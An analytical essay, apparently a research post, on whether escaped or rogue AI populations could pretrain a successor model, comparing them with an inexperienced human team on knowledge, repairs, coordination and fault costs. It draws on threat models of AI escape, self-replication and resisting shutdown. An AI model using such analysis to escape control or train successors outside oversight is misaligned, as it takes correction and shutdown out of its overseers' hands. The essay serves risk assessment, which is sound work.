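METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a threat model of this kind, called rogue replication, in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, cites METR for the idea that replication would let AI systems operate beyond human control. It adds, citing other researchers, that a replicating system could resist shutdown while continuously improving itself. But its list of the components of replication includes running cloud servers and copying weights, not training a model.

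The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as an AI system's ability to create or maintain "copies or variants" of itself. A lightly fine-tuned copy would presumably count as a variant, so a system could meet this definition without being able to pretrain a model.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026. They can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and by using better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, because they lack computing power and because even the laboratories' own models can't yet automate AI development. Real events have been slower. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October 2026 that AI systems had already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape was still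 hypothetical, though perhaps close.

A companion post, *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, compares four other stories of escaped AI. In the first, the AI keeps improving inside the company that built it, so it never needs its own cluster. In the second, an AI called Clippy takes over a billion devices and becomes far more powerful through highly parallel training. If that training were synchronous and the devices were as reliable as Meta's GPUs, a failure would interrupt it about every 0.2 seconds. In the third, the computing requirements are so large that rogue AIs probably couldn't improve quickly. The fourth doesn't cover self-improvement after the escape.

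The post treats computing power as the main limit and doesn't discuss the skill of running a large job. These stories were meant to explore the consequences of an escape, so their omission of this skill isn't evidence that it is unimportant.

Tests of real agents are more informative. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about two and a quarter hours, while it suggests replication would require tasks that take weeks. That comparison is out of date, because METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. The same agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment. But none of these results comes from a pretraining job, and it is much easier to check a program's behaviour than to tell whether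 a half-trained model is training properly.

### Five needs

To isolate the effect of inexperience, suppose a human team and an AI population each have a working cluster for the whole run. The people are good programmers who have never trained a large model.

| Need | Inexperienced human team | AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Must spend months reading | Already knows much of it, and can read the rest quickly |
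| Private lab records | Can hire people who remember some of them | Has only what is in its weights or in files it took |
| Practice at full scale | None at first | None at first |
| Physical repair and vendor support | Can get both under contract | Depends on people it may not be able to rely on |
| Steady coordination over weeks | Has a common employer, but needs sleep | Can work day and night, but may stall, repeat itself or split up |

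The population's clearest advantage is in published knowledge, which keeps growing more useful because some teams now release far more than a paper. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 380 checkpoints, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. A person would need weeks to study the logs, but copies of a model could divide them up. The copies would still have to find the logs, since a model released before November 2026 could hardly have learned from that release.

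Few releases are this complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open models and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. An AI that knows the literature may also fail to use it well. For example, Prime Intellect's agents were slow to connect two closely related optimizers.

### Copying a skill after someone has learned it

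Copies of a model can share lessons more easily than people can. If one copy discovers that a setting causes hangs, it can record that in a shared file, and every other copy can read the file before its next decision. A human team can keep one too, but people forget to read it, and they leave the team.

The population could in principle share tacit knowledge as well, without the laboratory visits that builders of the TEA laser needed. A model trained on a record of its own work might get better at reading a loss curve without being able to explain how. Any copy that ran the new weights would immediately have the same skill.

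Copying a model passes on its skills, but one copy has to acquire them first. A large run offers little practice, however many copies take part. Ten thousand copies watching the largest K2-Horizon run would all have seen the same 40 rollbacks.

Copies also tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer of some training code has a 30 percent chance of missing a bug. If five reviewers make mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 400. If they are copies that make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is still 30 percent. Real copies would fall in between, because they can look at different files or follow different instructions. A population with several different models would do better, and so would a human team whose members had trained in different places.

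### What the weights don't contain

A model can learn from private training records only if its developer included them in its training data or showed them to it later. Outsiders don't know how often laboratories train models on such records. If the model only read the records while doing a task, a copy of its weights would not include them, because they are stored only in files.

An inexperienced human team doesn't have these records either, but it can recruit someone who worked on an earlier run. That person might remember which alarms were harmless, or how a node behaved before it failed. This is probably the human team's largest advantage, but only if it can attract such people.

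Practice at full scale takes a lot of compute, but a short rehearsal is feasible. One day on all 16,384 of Meta's GPUs is about 393,000 GPU-hours, or 1.3 percent of what Llama 3 405B required. At six seconds a step, that day would cover 14,400 steps. This would expose a start that takes eight hours, as Upstage's did, or a crash that happens once every thousand steps, but not instability like the largest K2-Horizon model's around step 199,500. Neither group could practise for that without doing most of a run.

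### Who replaces the broken parts?

Software can't replace a dead GPU, but many failures don't require a new part, at least at first. *From Detection to Recovery* lists 17 failures in 55 days on Upstage's 63 nodes. Ten produced an NVIDIA error code. The recommended response was to restart the program for two of these ten, and to reset a GPU or reboot the node for the other eight. An agent with the right permissions could do all of this remotely.

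Some parts do fail permanently. At Upstage's failure rate, 63 nodes would have about 31 failures in 100 days. If one in five left a node unusable, which is only a guess, the cluster would lose about six nodes. Three spares would cover half of those, and a job designed to continue on fewer nodes would be running about 5 percent slower by the end. Larger clusters would lose a similar share of their nodes, so a single run might still finish without repairs, though more slowly.

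A failure in equipment that all the nodes share is more serious. If a storage server or central network switch broke and had no backup, the whole job would stop until a person fixed it. Faults are also harder to diagnose without suppliers. On Upstage's cluster, engineers searched 751 measurements for early warnings of the ten coded failures and found none that was consistently useful. Slow PCIe links and faulty network cards didn't produce GPU error codes. Upstage needed its suppliers' help to explain its slow start, and a population without ordinary business relationships would struggle to get such help.

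Most human teams don't repair their own machines either. Meta's OPT engineers relied on a cloud provider, and NVIDIA maintained the cluster that LLM360 used. The population is therefore at a disadvantage because it can't count on the people who do the repairs and answer technical questions, not because it can't do the repairs itself.

### Keeping a population on one task

A training run also needs someone to monitor it for weeks. Agents don't get tired, and having them watch the run overnight would have helped Upstage, where one manual recovery took 53 hours. But people had to step in repeatedly during Prime Intellect's first experiment, partly because one agent kept stopping.

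An AI population could easily fix some of this, for example with a simple program that prompts idle agents to continue. It is harder to replace a person who notices that an agent is solving the wrong problem. One copy could supervise another, but Prime Intellect's monitoring agent also made mistakes.

The copies might not have the same goals. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, 70 percent of the rogue AIs are trying to earn money and 20 percent are engaged in cyberwarfare, while only some join communities that work on AI development. These percentages are invented, but it is reasonable to expect the copies to pursue different goals. It is therefore hard to infer from a count of 100,000 copies how many would cooperate on a single run, or which of them could decide to stop it. People in a company can disagree just as strongly, but they usually know who has the final say.

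### Which model escapes?

The answer depends heavily on the model. A population based on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, wouldn't need to escape from a lab, but it would have no access to a lab's files.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how capable such a model could be. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

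These figures probably understate the gap to the most capable models because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. They also measure general ability rather than skill at running a training job. In Prime Intellect's contest on small training runs, the open-weight Kimi K3 was already behind Claude Fable 5 after one day.

A few more months of progress could give open-weight models the general ability that the best closed models have now, but not the closed labs' incident records, which would still be private.

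A model that escaped from a laboratory could be in a different position. In the storyline planned in *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, the escaped model has already started work on its successor, so leaving the company delays that work only slightly. That is plausible if the model takes the code, the test results and its own notes, but if it takes only its weights, it loses most of its head start. Even with the files, it would have to adapt them to a different cluster, and the Argonne and Barcelona teams found that settings that had worked elsewhere could fail on their machines.

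### What inexperience would cost

A rough estimate can separate two costs of inexperience. The first is slow recovery from problems that everyone can see. Llama 3 405B would have needed about 67 days of uninterrupted training. Meta had more than 90 percent effective training time, while OPT-175B's uptime was roughly 55 percent. The elapsed time is the useful time divided by that share:

67 / 0.90 = 74 days

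67 / 0.55 = 122 days

A fall from 90 to 55 percent therefore multiplies the elapsed time and the GPU-hours by about 1.6. This estimate is probably pessimistic for a new group today, because public software now handles many of the failures that the OPT engineers dealt with by hand.

The extra 48 days would matter partly because other models keep improving. If open-weight models stay about 93 days behind closed ones, a model as good as today's best closed one will be free to download in about 93 days. A 74-day run would finish before then, but a 122-day run would not.

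The second loss comes from a silent fault that makes the whole run worthless, such as a bug in the initial weights. How much the group loses depends on when it finds the fault.

| What happens | Total days | Compared with a good run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% effective training time, no silent fault | 74 | 1.0 |
| 90%, restart after a fault found 9% of the way through | 81 | 1.1 |
| 55%, no silent fault | 122 | 1.6 |
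| 90%, restart after a fault found at the end | 149 | 2.0 |
| 55%, restart after a fault found at the end | 244 | 3.3 |

The SmolLM3 team found its bug 9 percent of the way through training. A bug found that early would add only a week here, while one found at the end would double the total time. Slow recovery may still add more time on average, because it adds 64 percent to every run. A fault that doubles the total would have to occur in 64 percent of runs to add as much.

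The average is a good guide for a company that trains many models but misleading for a group that can make only one attempt. Suppose the group has the cluster for 80 days. With 55 percent effective training time, it gets 44 useful days and can train on about two thirds of the planned text. The model will be worse than intended but probably still useful. If the group instead works at 90 percent and discovers on day 74 that the initial weights were wrong, the remaining six days are enough for about 8 percent of a new run.

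The group also has to be able to stop early. A run that gradually lowers its learning rate follows a schedule with a fixed end, so engineers who realise they are late have to change the schedule. The K2-Horizon team held the rate constant in most of its pretraining runs and averaged the final checkpoints instead of lowering the rate at the end. A group that did the same could decide much later how long to train.

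More attempts also raise the odds that at least one succeeds. If a ruinous fault has a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed until the end, a single attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, and three independent attempts have a 99.2 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts may not be independent, since a group might repeat a mistake it hadn't understood, or learn from the first failure and do better. The 20 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has published the failure rate of large runs.

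A group that copied the K2-Horizon recipe exactly could compare its loss with the public logs every few hundred steps, and might catch a bug like SmolLM3's within days. This would help an AI population as much as a human team. But to train a better model than K2-Horizon, the group would have to change the recipe, and it would then be less clear whether a difference in loss came from a fault or from the change.

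### Smaller models and clusters

A group training a smaller model has more room for mistakes. Under the Chinchilla rule, training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model half as large needs a quarter of the computation, so a group could train four of them with the computation needed for the larger one.

It could also work its way up. Training models at an eighth, a quarter and a half of the final size would take

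1/64 + 1/16 + 1/4 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the computation of the final run. These runs would catch many coding errors, and their loss curves would help the group predict what the large model should do. They could still miss an instability that appears only at full size. If the group stopped at one of the smaller models, it would have a safer project but a weaker successor, which might be less capable than the AI that trained it.

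A smaller cluster would lose a smaller share of its time to restarts, but a silent fault would still ruin the same share of its work. With 1,024 GPUs and Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, half-hour restarts would use only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent on Meta's cluster, so clumsy recovery would hardly matter. But Llama 3's 67 days of training would take nearly three years. A silent fault would take longer to find, and losing nine percent of the run would mean losing about 96 days instead of six.

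More efficient designs change this trade-off. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 23.6 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighteenth of Llama 3 405B's total. At Meta's speed, the training would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, or 60 days on 1,024 GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models often run less efficiently, so it could well take twice as long.

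At Llama 3's failure rate, a run of 1.5 million GPU-hours would have only about 30 unexpected interruptions, and existing software could handle most of them. The model's rollbacks, which mostly followed loss spikes, were more numerous and required more judgment from the engineers. For a new group attempting a run of this size, instability and silent faults would be bigger risks than broken machines.
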